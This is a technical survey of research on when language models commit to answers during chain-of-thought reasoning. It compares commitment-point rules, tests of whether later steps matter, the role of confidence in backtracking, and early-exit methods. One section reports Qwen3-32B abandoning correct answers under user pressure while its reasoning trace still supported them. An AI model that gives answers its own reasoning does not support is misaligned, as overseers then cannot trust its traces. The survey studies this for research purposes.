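Changing a model's reasoning may change its answer even when removing the reasoning does not. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues tested this on 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In one version, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In another, GPT-5 made small edits to the model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

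| Task | Answers changed with no reasoning (%) | Answers changed with wrong reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Logic | 0–20 | 18–40 |
| Social | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | 10–52 | 16–54 |

In the most revealing case, anachronisms, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and the models usually gave the same answers without any reasoning. Yet wrong reasoning changed more than half of these answers in every model. The models leaned strongly toward an answer early on but still used the reasoning text when they answered. Cox and colleagues describe the results as consistent with an early but provisional answer.

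## Where in the trace does the answer become fixed?

A model can abandon the answer it favors early on, so researchers also look for the point after which the answer stops changing. Their estimates range from the first fifth of the trace to its last few steps. The studies disagree partly because they define this point differently and include different traces in their analyses.

### Rules for finding the commitment point

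Parekh and Goyal look for the first correct answer. They force an answer after every step and take the earliest step at which it matches the reference answer a\*:

c = min{t : Aₜ = a\*}.

The researchers label every step after the commitment point as performative, even if the model changes its answer again. If no prefix gives the correct answer, the trace has no commitment point, and they label none of its steps as performative.

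Datta and colleagues treat the answer as fixed from its last change onward. Their rule compares the model's answers only with one another, so it needs no answer key. Dalton's stricter rule requires the forced answer to be correct at one point and at every later point tested.

Scalena and colleagues take the step with the largest jump in confidence,

i\* = the step i with the highest value of pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

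Other rules require lasting confidence. For yes-or-no questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, look for the earliest token at which the eventual answer's log-probability exceeds the other answer's by at least 2, a confidence of about 0.88. The eventual answer must then stay ahead until the model states it, but its confidence may fall below 0.88. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use a stricter rule for their continuation distributions, requiring the probability to stay above the threshold to the end.

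The invented five-step trace from the earlier examples shows how the rules differ. The model assigns A the highest probability until step 2. The probability of B then jumps from 0.25 to 0.80 at step 3 and passes 0.9 at step 4.

| Rule | If B is correct | If A is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | Step 3 | Start |
| Correct from here on | Step 3 | Never |
| Last change of answer | Step 3 | Step 3 |
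| Largest jump in confidence | Step 3 | Step 3 |
| Lasting confidence above 0.9 | Step 4 | Step 4 |

If A is correct, the first-correct rule marks the answer as settled immediately, even though the model ends on B. The rule then labels the rest of the trace performative, including step 3, where the model switched away from A.

When a trace ends correctly, the first correct answer always appears at or before the last change of answer, and lasting confidence begins at or after that change. A brief switch to another answer late in the trace widens the gap between the first correct answer and the last change, because it delays only the last change.

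The largest jump in confidence can fall anywhere in a trace, and every trace has one, even if confidence rises evenly or falls again afterwards. The result also depends on which answer's probability the researchers track. Scalena and colleagues' main text uses the probability of whichever answer is ahead, while an appendix uses the probability of the eventual answer. Step 3 has the largest jump either way, 0.25 by the first measure and 0.55 by the second. But the first measure also shows a gain of 0.15 at step 2, although that step moved the model towards A.

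### How often the answer changes

Across four kinds of task, Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries. When it did, it wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. These are averages, and the results differ greatly between tasks. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B after smoothing, which removes brief changes in the answer.

| Task | Answer never changes (%) | Tokens after the last change | Share of the trace after it (%) |
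|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67 | 867 | 43 |
| Numerical answer | 24 | 1,193 | 52 |
| Search query | 63 | 107 | 45 |
| Choice of tool | 99 | 856 | 57 |

The 760 figure appears to be the unweighted average of the four token counts, which is 756. Without smoothing, the average would be 549. The tool-selection count comes from only about 12 of 1,000 traces, but giving every changed trace equal weight would lower the average only to about 720.

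The last column evidently leaves out traces in which the answer never changed. Otherwise the share for tool selection would be nearly 100%, because the paper's formula places all of such a trace after the commitment point. Including these traces would raise the average share for multiple choice from 43% to about 81%. Both figures are reasonable: 43% is how much of the text follows a change of answer when there is one, and 81% is how much an ideal stopping rule could skip without changing the forced answer.

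An answer can stay the same throughout a trace and still be wrong. Datta and colleagues also tested Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Accuracy was only 5%, yet the smoothed answer never changed in 49% of traces. Under the first-correct rule, most traces on this exam would probably have no commitment point.

Smoothing matters more on hard mathematics. On problems from the 2026 AIME competition, the raw answer changed 14 times per trace on average, and 16% of the tokens came after the last change. With smoothing, the answer changed twice, and 33% of the tokens came after the last change. These figures are imprecise because the competition has only 30 problems a year, but they show that smoothing out brief flips can make the measured commitment point much earlier.

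### A sudden jump in confidence

Scalena and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and the 26B version of Gemma 4. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, ZebraLogic and GPQA-Diamond. To compare traces, they rescaled confidence so that 0 is its level without reasoning and 1 is its level after the full trace.

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, most of the rescaled values were close to 0 or 1, with few in between. The largest jump in a trace was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (95% interval 4.3 to 4.9), so a single sentence usually accounted for most of the change. Rescaling forces each trace to start at 0 and end at 1, but it does not force the values in the middle to cluster near 0 and 1, so the clustering is good evidence that confidence tends to jump. Averaging over many traces would hide this pattern, because jumps at different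 places would blur into a smooth rise.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern, an abrupt shift from a period of high entropy over the possible answers to one of low entropy.

In about 41% of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, the model favoured at least one different answer before the jump, with confidence above the halfway level. Traces with more of these intermediate answers were longer, with a median of 428 tokens for none, 609 for one and 904 for two or more. The same intermediate answers tended to recur when the model tried a problem again. In a typical pair of traces, 71% of the distinct intermediate answers appeared in both, so the problem itself probably determines much of which answers the model passes through.

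Across the four sets of questions, the jump came 13–23% of the way through the trace for Gemma 4 and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family affects the jump's position more than the difficulty of the task does, whereas Boppana and colleagues had found a clear contrast between easy and hard questions.

The choice of traces may explain much of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which confidence in the correct answer rose too little. This left only traces in which the model starts with a wrong answer and ends with the correct one. On an easy set of questions, this filter removes most of the cases in which the answer was available from the start, and those cases account for much of the contrast that Boppana and colleagues saw.

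The researchers sampled 8,000 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH, 16 for each of 500 problems, but the comparison of jumps covers only 3,119 of them. They also discarded traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one. This removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of Gemma 4's 90 AIME traces.

They attribute that high rate to Gemma 4's tendency to write arithmetic inside the answer box, as in "21+56-7=70". This raises a doubt about the model's early commitment points, because if it can finish a calculation in the box, some of its forced answers may include work done after the cut. The collision rule removes some of these cases, but probably not all.

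### Sums that settle late

Dalton studied the addition of two numbers with four or six digits, a task in which every intermediate result is known. Three checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved after successive stages of training, each wrote out their working for the same 77 problems, which gave 231 traces. Dalton cut each trace after every heading, sentence or arithmetic step, and at each cut asked all three checkpoints for the sum.

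The checkpoints could often answer correctly before any reasoning. In a separate comparison on sums of two to six digits, the fully trained checkpoint was right 87% of the time without reasoning and 93% with it. But when Dalton supplied the first few steps of a trace that ended correctly, accuracy fell sharply, stayed low or unstable through much of the trace, and recovered near the end.

A prefix that stops partway through the tens column contains individual digits and partial results, and a model forced to answer there may repeat one of them. So the drop in the sum's probability is probably not the loss of a known answer, an interpretation Dalton warns against. Dalton also notes that the late recovery could come from finishing the calculation, combining earlier results or checking them.

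Trajectories settled on the correct answer late in the trace. Dalton grouped the results by the length of the numbers, the checkpoint that wrote the trace, and the checkpoint that answered. Halfway through the trace, 0% to 18.8% of trajectories, depending on the group, had reached an answer that was correct at that point and at every later test. The range was 0% to 44.4% at 80% of the trace and 40.0% to 84.4% at the end.

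Some of this lateness comes from the method. Dalton kept traces that ended in a wrong answer, and these can never count as committed. In two-thirds of the groups, one checkpoint wrote the trace and a different one gave the answer. The rule also lets one bad reading near the end cancel all the correct ones before it. Traces in a related experiment averaged about 28 steps. At that length, if every answer had truly settled by halfway and each later reading had an independent 5% chance of failing, only about half of the trajectories would appear settled by then.

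That is still far more than 18.8%, and the U-shaped curve, which does not depend on the strict rule, also shows low accuracy in the middle. The forced answers really were unstable on this task. Dalton did not sample continuations from the same prefixes, so we don't know whether the model's eventual answer was equally uncertain.

A strict rule can still give an early result. *Settle* (2026), a paper on learning when to stop reasoning, also requires the answer to stay correct at every later reading. On MATH-500, 88% of Qwen3-4B's traces settled by this rule, at a median of 21% of the way through. For Qwen3-8B, 85% settled, at a median of 19%, and for a Nemotron model, 84% settled, at a median of 32%. These medians exclude traces that never settled, which makes them look earlier in comparison with Dalton's figures. About 44% of all Qwen3-4B traces had settled by the 21% mark, still more than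 twice the highest share Dalton found at the halfway point.

The kind of trace is a likely reason for the difference. Qwen3-4B wrote about 4,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem, and a reasoning model often spends much of a long trace rechecking a result it has already found. Dalton chose a version of Olmo trained to be brief. This model adds column by column, so the complete sum appears only when the last column is done.

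### Wrong answers that settle early

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, studied only wrong answers. Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote out its reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions about images. For each wrong answer, they scored the options at five evenly spaced checkpoints from the start of the trace to its end. They counted the answer as fixed from the first checkpoint where the option the model eventually chose ranked highest and stayed highest.

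On average across five sets of questions, 33.8% of wrong answers were already settled by the midpoint of the trace, and the other two-thirds or so settled later. If the four options were ranked at random at the halfway and three-quarter checkpoints, only about 6% of wrong answers would appear settled by the midpoint.

The rule sets no minimum confidence, so it counts some of these answers as fixed when they have only a small lead. On average, the correct option began slightly ahead, with a probability of 0.285 against 0.268 for the wrong option. After a quarter of the trace, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266. A rule that required lasting confidence above 0.9 would probably place many of these errors later or find no commitment point. Five checkpoints can also miss a change that reverses between two of them, so answers can look settled earlier than they would if probabilities were measured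 after every sentence.

Pan and colleagues also showed that shifting the model's attention could change a settled answer even when the trace stayed the same. They had the model write its final answer again with some of its attention moved from text that favoured the chosen option to relevant parts of the image. This corrected 7% to 18% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1% to 3% of its right answers wrong. Having the model answer again without this shift made little difference.

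The study left out correct answers, so it cannot show whether errors settle earlier than correct answers do. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared the two in a related model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on mathematical questions about images. Confidence in the eventual answer rose at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong, so an operator who sees confidence rise early can't tell from the timing alone whether the model is right.

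### Why the estimates differ

| Study and model | Questions | Traces counted | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Multiple choice | Answer changes at least once | Last change, smoothed | 43% of the trace comes afterwards |
| Scalena and colleagues, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, logic, science | Begin wrong, end right | Largest jump | 13–23% of the way through |
| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | Mathematics, logic, science | Begin wrong, end right | Largest jump | 43–68% of the way through |
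| *Settle*, Qwen3-4B | Competition mathematics | The 88% that settle | Correct from here on | Median 21% of the way through |
| Dalton, Olmo-3-7B | Addition | All, including wrong ones | Correct from here on | 0–19% of traces settled by halfway |
| Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Images, multiple choice | Wrong answers only | Chosen option leads from here on | 34% of errors settled by halfway |

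The rows for Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b differ only in the model. Every other pair of rows differs in several ways, so the table can't show which factor matters most. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

The task strongly affects when the answer becomes fixed, even when the model and the rule stay the same. For Qwen3-4B, the share of traces with no change of answer ranged from 24% on numerical questions to 99% on tool selection. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* provides a tighter comparison, using short, fixed-format replies from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The answer became stable about 60% of the way to the verdict when the question was whether the sum of four numbers was even, and about 15% of the way when it was whether one sum was larger than another. A model can often guess which of two sums is larger from the size of the numbers, but changing one digit can change whether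 a total is even.

The model matters about as much. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b reached their largest jump at very different points on the same sets of questions, measured by the same rule. Changing the reasoning effort of a single model can have a similar effect. When Datta and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on numerical questions, 28% of the trace came after the last smoothed change at medium effort, and 52% at high effort. Studies report the commitment point as a fraction of the trace, so a model that checks its work for longer will seem to commit earlier. If two models each need 1,000 tokens to find an answer, and one then writes 500 more while the other writes 4,000 more, their commitment points fall at 67% and 20%.

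Dalton's experiment shows most clearly how the definition of the commitment point changes the result. On sums that a checkpoint can answer without reasoning, a first-correct rule that included the empty prefix would put the commitment point at the start. The stricter rule, applied to the same forced answers, usually puts it near the end or finds none.

Suppose half the traces in a set have the same answer throughout and the rest settle 60% of the way through. The average commitment point is 30% across all the traces, but 60% if the constant ones are excluded. Filters like those of Scalena and colleagues therefore make the average later on questions that a model can often answer immediately. The medians in *Settle* leave out traces that never settle, which makes commitment look earlier.

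The results are closer when the conditions are similar. Datta et al. and Scalena et al. both tested gpt-oss-20b at medium effort on mathematics problems, and both sets of figures exclude traces whose answer was right from the start and never changed. Datta et al. found that the last change of answer came roughly 72–75% of the way through the trace, depending on smoothing. Scalena et al. found that the largest jump in confidence came 43–68% of the way through, across all four of their question sets. Some gap is expected, because a model's answer can still flip briefly after its confidence has jumped.

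A direct test would apply every rule to the same unfiltered set of traces. This would take little extra computation, because all the rules can use a single series of forced answers and their probabilities.

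## Do steps written after the answer is fixed still matter?

If a model's current answer stops changing a third of the way through its trace, the other two-thirds may still be useful, because useful text can leave the answer unchanged. An answer trajectory therefore cannot establish that the later text is a post-hoc justification, though studies of the commitment point often draw this conclusion.

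### A check that passes

When a model rechecks a correct result, its current answer stays the same whether the check would have caught an error or approved any number. A single trace cannot show which kind of check it was.

The value of a check depends on what happens across many traces. If e is the chance that the result is wrong, d the chance that the check corrects a wrong result, and f the chance that it spoils a right one, the check changes accuracy by

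e × d − (1 − e) × f.

With e = 0.1, d = 0.6 and f = 0, the check adds six percentage points of accuracy but leaves the answer unchanged in 94% of traces.

When a check corrects the answer, the answer changes, so any rule based on the last change of answer places the commitment point at that check or later. Steps after the commitment point therefore never include a successful correction, however good the model is at checking.

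Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, estimated how often checks find an error. They had GPT-5 read traces from four open-weight models on competition mathematics and pick out the steps where a model comments on its own reasoning. These steps often made up a third or more of the trace. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40–58% of them rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others changed strategy. About 5–15% of the rechecks found an error, and the rest confirmed the result.

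Long and colleagues conclude that models check too much. This has some support, since the models commented on their reasoning more often on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME problems, where mistakes are more likely. But a check that finds an error one time in ten may be worth its tokens. If a trace contained ten checks, each with an independent 5% chance of finding an error, about 40% of traces would include a correction. Real checks are not independent, because models often recheck the same result. Many corrections also concern an intermediate result that might not have affected the answer.

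### Altering the text before and after the commitment point

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later text matters by changing numbers before or after the commitment point and then forcing the model to answer. They define the commitment point as the sentence with the largest jump in confidence. The table shows their results for gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, where they raised or lowered each changed number by 1 to 5.

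| Numbers altered (%) | Answer survives when the earlier text is altered (%) | Answer survives when the later text is altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61 | 95 |
| 50 | 27 | 72 |

The two conditions differ in more than the location of the altered text. When the researchers altered the later text, they left the original derivation intact, so the model could still take its answer from there. When they altered the derivation, they also deleted everything after it, including any check that might have exposed the altered numbers. A fairer comparison would add a condition that alters the derivation but keeps the original later text.

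Copying may also explain some of the 39 points lost when the earlier text is altered. The sentence with the largest jump in confidence probably often states the answer. If the answer appears once in the earlier text, altering 20% of the numbers will change it in a fifth of runs, and a model that copies it will answer wrongly. That could account for about half of the loss.

The experiment also cannot show whether the model would have caught a mistake after the commitment point, because of how the study chose its traces. It kept only traces that began with a wrong answer and ended with the right one, and in all of them the unaltered text up to the commitment point was enough to produce the right answer. Any later check was therefore checking a correct answer, which a sound check would pass. The experiment is still good evidence that the later text was unnecessary in these traces.

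Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later text useless. They measured only its effect on a forced answer, and they note that the text might also adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions.

### Giving the check an error to find

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, came closer to the missing condition. They cut the trace immediately after a step and measured the model's confidence in its original answer four times, with the numbers in the earlier steps either intact or altered, and the numbers in the step itself either intact or altered. These invented values show how a passing check might score:

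| | Confidence with the check intact | Confidence with the check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The check seems to have no effect when the earlier steps are intact, but it restores much of the model's confidence in the original answer when they are altered. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two differences, which is 0.255 here.

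Models only sometimes use a check in this way. In one of the paper's examples, the model followed a correct self-check and recovered the right answer despite the altered numbers before it. In another, it did not use an equally correct check and gave a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues could also make a model use a check it had not been using by adding a vector to the activations at that step, so the model could process the check but was not using it to reach its answer.

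The researchers call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On MATH problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most steps that score above this threshold still have small effects. For R1-Distill-7B on AIME, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

Later steps scored higher on average than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if models stopped using their text after settling on an answer. This may be partly because late steps often repeat the answer, which a model forced to answer right afterward can copy. These scores, like others based on forced answers, also undervalue steps that prepare for later ones.

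### Measuring the loss of confidence

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested three chat models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, ProntoQA and GSM8K. They made one step wrong, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and deleted every step after it. They then compared the model's margin, L, with its margin after the complete, correct reasoning. The margin is the logit of the correct answer's token minus the highest logit of any other token. Their score, normalised logit difference decay (NLDD), is

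NLDD = 100 × (L(clean) − L(corrupted)) / |L(clean)|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50. (The paper also divides both margins by the typical spread of the model's logits to make models comparable, but this constant cancels out of the formula.)

On GSM8K, the average score was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B, so a wrong step usually removed most of the model's lead for the correct answer. On ProntoQA, the scores were 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma. (The paper's text swaps the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama scores, but both of its tables give them as shown here.) Gemma answered 99% of these questions correctly, yet became more confident in the right answer when its reasoning was damaged and cut short.

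Ye and colleagues define a "reasoning horizon" as the step where corruption has the largest average effect. They place it 70–85% of the way through the reasoning and conclude that later steps contribute little or do harm. Their table gives a wider range, from 63% to 100%. In two of the nine combinations of model and task, the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps. In the other seven, later steps have smaller average effects because the horizon is defined as the step with the largest.

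The researchers acknowledge that a low score could mean either that the model relies little on that step or that the steps before it were already enough. Their method also deletes any later step that could have corrected the error, so it does not test whether checking works.

### Steps labelled "confabulated"

Li and colleagues found that their logit-lens readings matched the written text at 61.9% of steps. They sorted the disagreements into five overlapping types, the largest of which, "confabulated steps", received 58.0% of the labels. The paper describes these steps as text that continues after the model has internally settled on its answer, but its definition of the type is much broader.

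The lens and the text disagree when either the lens gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3 or the text so far mentions that answer, but not both. A disagreement counts as confabulated if the probability changed by less than 0.02 between neighbouring steps, even if the probability is low.

Suppose the correct answer is 16, and a model begins by writing that the answer could be 12, 16 or 20. The text has mentioned the correct answer. If the lens gives 16 a probability near zero for the next ten steps, while the model is still calculating, all ten steps count as confabulated even though the model has not settled on an answer.

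This may be common. About 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the lens did not reach the correct answer at least two steps before the text did. In those traces, the lens was at most about a step ahead of the text, unless the text never mentioned the correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the lens missed an answer that the model had just written. Qwen2.5-14B derived a lower bound of 16, but the lens gave 16 a probability of 0.00. One step later, when the model wrote that the minimum value was 16, the probability was 1.00.

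Tracking only the correct answer causes another problem. If a model is going to give a wrong answer and mentions the right one to reject it, the lens reading may stay near zero for the rest of the trace. Each of those steps would then count as confabulated, so the label can cover both ordinary mistakes and unnecessary text.

Li and colleagues examined 1,704 of these steps in 314 traces to show that they do no checking, and found that the model never changed its answer during one. This result follows almost entirely from the definition of the label, since a check that changed the answer would have changed the probability and received a different label. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.85 in this sample, so these steps fit the paper's description, but they are less than 2% of the roughly 100,000 steps with the label.

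The researchers also ran three experiments that intervene on the model or its text.

In the truncation test, the researchers cut traces at a confabulated step and forced an answer, then did the same at a random step in the same trace. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher at the confabulated step than at the random step, and 2.8 points higher than at a step one or two places away. But the researchers had chosen the confabulated step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, so a forced answer there should be unusually accurate. Even with this advantage, the difference from nearby steps was close to zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

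The donor test keeps the whole trace but replaces one confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace. This is a better test of whether the model uses the step. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average, compared with about 2 points for replacing a different step in the same trace. But the effect varied widely between tasks. Replacing the confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on ProntoQA and raised it by 9.7 points on a task about tracking swapped objects. If the step was a check that passed, replacing it should leave the answer unchanged anyway.

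In the ablation test, they changed an activation h along the direction d that the model's output weights assign to the correct answer's token:

h′ = h − α(h · d)d.

An α of 1 removes that component, and larger values reverse it. The researchers tried values up to 10 and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's probability. In R1-Distill-32B, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on ProsQA, a task about finding routes through a graph, but that is only 11 of 20 questions. Some outputs collapsed into repeated fragments of a word. The test shows that the model needs this direction to write the answer, but it gives little evidence of when the model decided on it.

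The ProsQA results are also a reason not to assume that text is useless when it rarely agrees with the lens. The two agreed at fewer than 40% of steps in all nine of the paper's main models, though they agreed at 93% of steps in a tenth model that the researchers tested separately. But the main models that were also tested without reasoning got almost no questions right that way, and more than 94% right with reasoning.

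Li and colleagues also tested whether extra checking changes answers. On 40 questions per task, they let the model finish reasoning, then added a sentence telling it to verify each step and let it continue. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on a logical deduction task rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ProntoQA fell from 87.5% to 65.0%. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond also rose sharply, but it started at 0% and 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The models had probably failed to give readable answers at first, so the second attempt may have fixed the format rather than the reasoning.

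### Do expressions of doubt reflect real uncertainty?

Models often write "Wait" or "Let me reconsider" after reaching an answer. If they did this equally often at every level of confidence, the expressed doubt would be only a stylistic habit.

Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label such steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux. In 215 traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout, and they compared these with the other 307.

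| Type of step | Share of steps in confident traces (%) | Share of steps in other traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Sudden realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The table supports a weaker claim. The steps are about twice as common in the less confident traces, and if all traces were equally long, nearly a quarter of the steps would be in the confident traces. The less confident group also includes traces with low but steady confidence, so the comparison does not isolate shifts. Harder questions could also explain the difference by both lowering the probe's confidence and prompting more second thoughts, even if no particular "Wait" reflected a change at that moment.

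A closer link in time would be stronger evidence, but the results on timing are mixed. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of at least 20% in the probability of the leading answer and checked the ten steps around each change for reconsiderations. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as elsewhere on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, they tended to come before the shift. These patterns changed substantially when the researchers used a different window or threshold.

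Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested the link by intervening. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models on five sets of questions and marked every sentence in which a model proposed an answer it could have stopped at. In 84–89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it about five to nine times on average. These repeats could have followed checks that passed or checks that could never have failed.

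To find a direction for confidence, the researchers interrupted the model after each proposal and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings. For comparison, they built a second direction from the difference between final proposals, after which the model stopped, and earlier ones.

Pushing activations towards higher confidence at the end of a proposal lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or similar by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Pushing towards lower confidence raised it by 36 to 42 percentage points. The stopping direction had similar effects on the next word but much less effect on stated confidence. Ratings differed between pushing up and pushing down by about 0.6 to 1.2 points with the stopping direction, compared with 4 to 6 points with the confidence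 direction. The confidence direction therefore does more than change whether the model stops.

Rewriting the proposal to sound confident hardly changed the probability that a backtracking word came next, while a full-strength push cut it by about half or more. When the researchers kept pushing after a mid-trace proposal, pushing toward higher confidence led to about four fewer later proposals and 1,300 fewer tokens on average, while pushing toward lower confidence added about five proposals and 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case.

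Starting the push at the beginning of the trace hurt accuracy more. Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, and waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the loss. With four attempts at each of 30 problems, that drop is only six attempts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early overconfidence stops the model from backtracking when it needs to. If so, the same kind of doubt is useful early in a trace but mostly redundant after the model has found the answer.

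These experiments are good evidence that confidence can influence backtracking, so written doubt is not purely a matter of style. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show how much confidence influences backtracking in ordinary use. In R1-Distill-32B, the projection of a proposal's activation onto the confidence direction did not correlate with whether the model stopped at that proposal.

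### When the answer departs from the trace

A model may settle on an answer before its trace ends, and it can also give an answer that its trace does not support. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked Qwen3-32B questions and then challenged its answer eight times, for instance by expressing doubt, appealing to experts or suggesting a wrong option. The challenges contained no new evidence. When Qwen3-32B first abandoned a correct answer, they used a language model to judge whether the reasoning in that reply still reached the correct one.

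| Questions | Thinking mode | Correct answers later abandoned (%) | Trace still correct when that happened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency (general knowledge) | On | 12.0 | 50.7 |
| MT-Consistency (general knowledge) | Off | 30.1 | 12.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5 | 50.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1 | 14.6 |

In one case, the user asked only "Are you sure?" The model worked through the question again and reached C in its trace, but then answered D. GPT-4o independently reviewed 100 cases in which a correct trace preceded a wrong answer. It agreed that the trace reached the correct answer in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13, and disagreed in one.

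Multiplying the two columns supports a more modest claim than Li, Krishnan and Padman's conclusion that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. Thinking raised the share of initially correct questions that ended with a correct trace but a wrong answer from about 4% to 6% on MT-Consistency, and from about 5% to 9% on MMLU-Pro. The share that ended with a wrong answer and a trace that no longer supported the correct one changed more, falling from about 26% to 6% and from about 32% to 9%. Most of the rise to 50% therefore comes from reasoning preventing this second kind of failure.

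The researchers also measured the probability of each option directly after the trace, as in forced answering. In the cases with a correct trace and a wrong answer, the correct option had an average probability of 0.82 and was the most likely next token 84% of the time. A forced answer at the end of the trace would usually have been right, even though the model gave the user a wrong one.

Li, Krishnan and Padman suspect that a wrong option named by the user influences the model as it writes its reply, because the failures cluster in rounds where the user names one. Chance may also contribute if the model samples its answers, since a model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.82 will sometimes pick another letter, and the study selected the cases where the reply was wrong.

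Having the model rewrite its reply to match the trace's conclusion did not solve the problem. On MT-Consistency, rewriting corrected the answer in 13% of the cases where the method intervened and made it worse in 56%. The researchers attribute this to traces that, after repeated challenges, mention both the correct option and the one the user suggested, so the model often uses the wrong one when it rewrites.

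## Can the measurements shorten or improve reasoning?

Operators can use the measurements for early exit, ending a trace once further text is unlikely to change the answer. Developers can also use them in training to teach a model to write less after it has found its answer.

### Stopping at a confident answer

*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) introduced DEER, a method that checks whether to stop reasoning wherever the model seems about to change direction. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) gives the details of the stopping rule.

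1. Let the model reason until it writes a word such as "Wait".
2. Add the start of a boxed answer, and let the model complete it. This is the trial answer.
3. Average the probabilities of the trial answer's tokens to get a confidence.
4. If the confidence passes a threshold, end the trace and let the model answer. Otherwise, go back to the trace and continue.

Yang and colleagues tested DEER on 11 models and 10 benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. They report that it shortened traces by 19.1% to 80.1% on average and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%.

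According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), Qwen3 models are too confident in their trial answers, so DEER also requires the model to write the marker that closes the trace immediately after the trial answer. On MATH-500, using the marker alone gave higher accuracy than using the confidence threshold alone. The researchers attribute this to training, in which models learn to close the trace after an answer they judge correct.

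### Stopping when answers agree

Dynasor, a system from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, ignores confidence and checks whether trial answers have stopped changing. Every 64 tokens, it adds the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the start of a boxed answer. It records the model's reply, deletes the interruption and lets the model continue. If a reply contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm", Dynasor leaves it out of the comparison. It then calculates

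C = (number of the last w trial answers that match the newest one) / w

and ends the trace when C reaches a threshold. If the last four answers are 12, 18, 18 and 18, C is 0.75.

The two rules can return different answers. In the invented five-step trace from earlier examples, the trial answers are A, A, A, B, B, B. A rule that requires three matching answers stops at step 2 and returns A. A rule that requires confidence above 0.9 stops at step 4 and returns B.

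Dynasor used 11–29% fewer tokens at the same accuracy with three distilled DeepSeek models on competition mathematics. The paper's headline saving of up to 50% comes from methods that combine many attempts at a problem, not from single traces. In principle, single traces could be shortened further. On one contest, a model wrote a median of 2,700 tokens, but its forced answers were typically correct by token 830, though finding that point requires the answer key.

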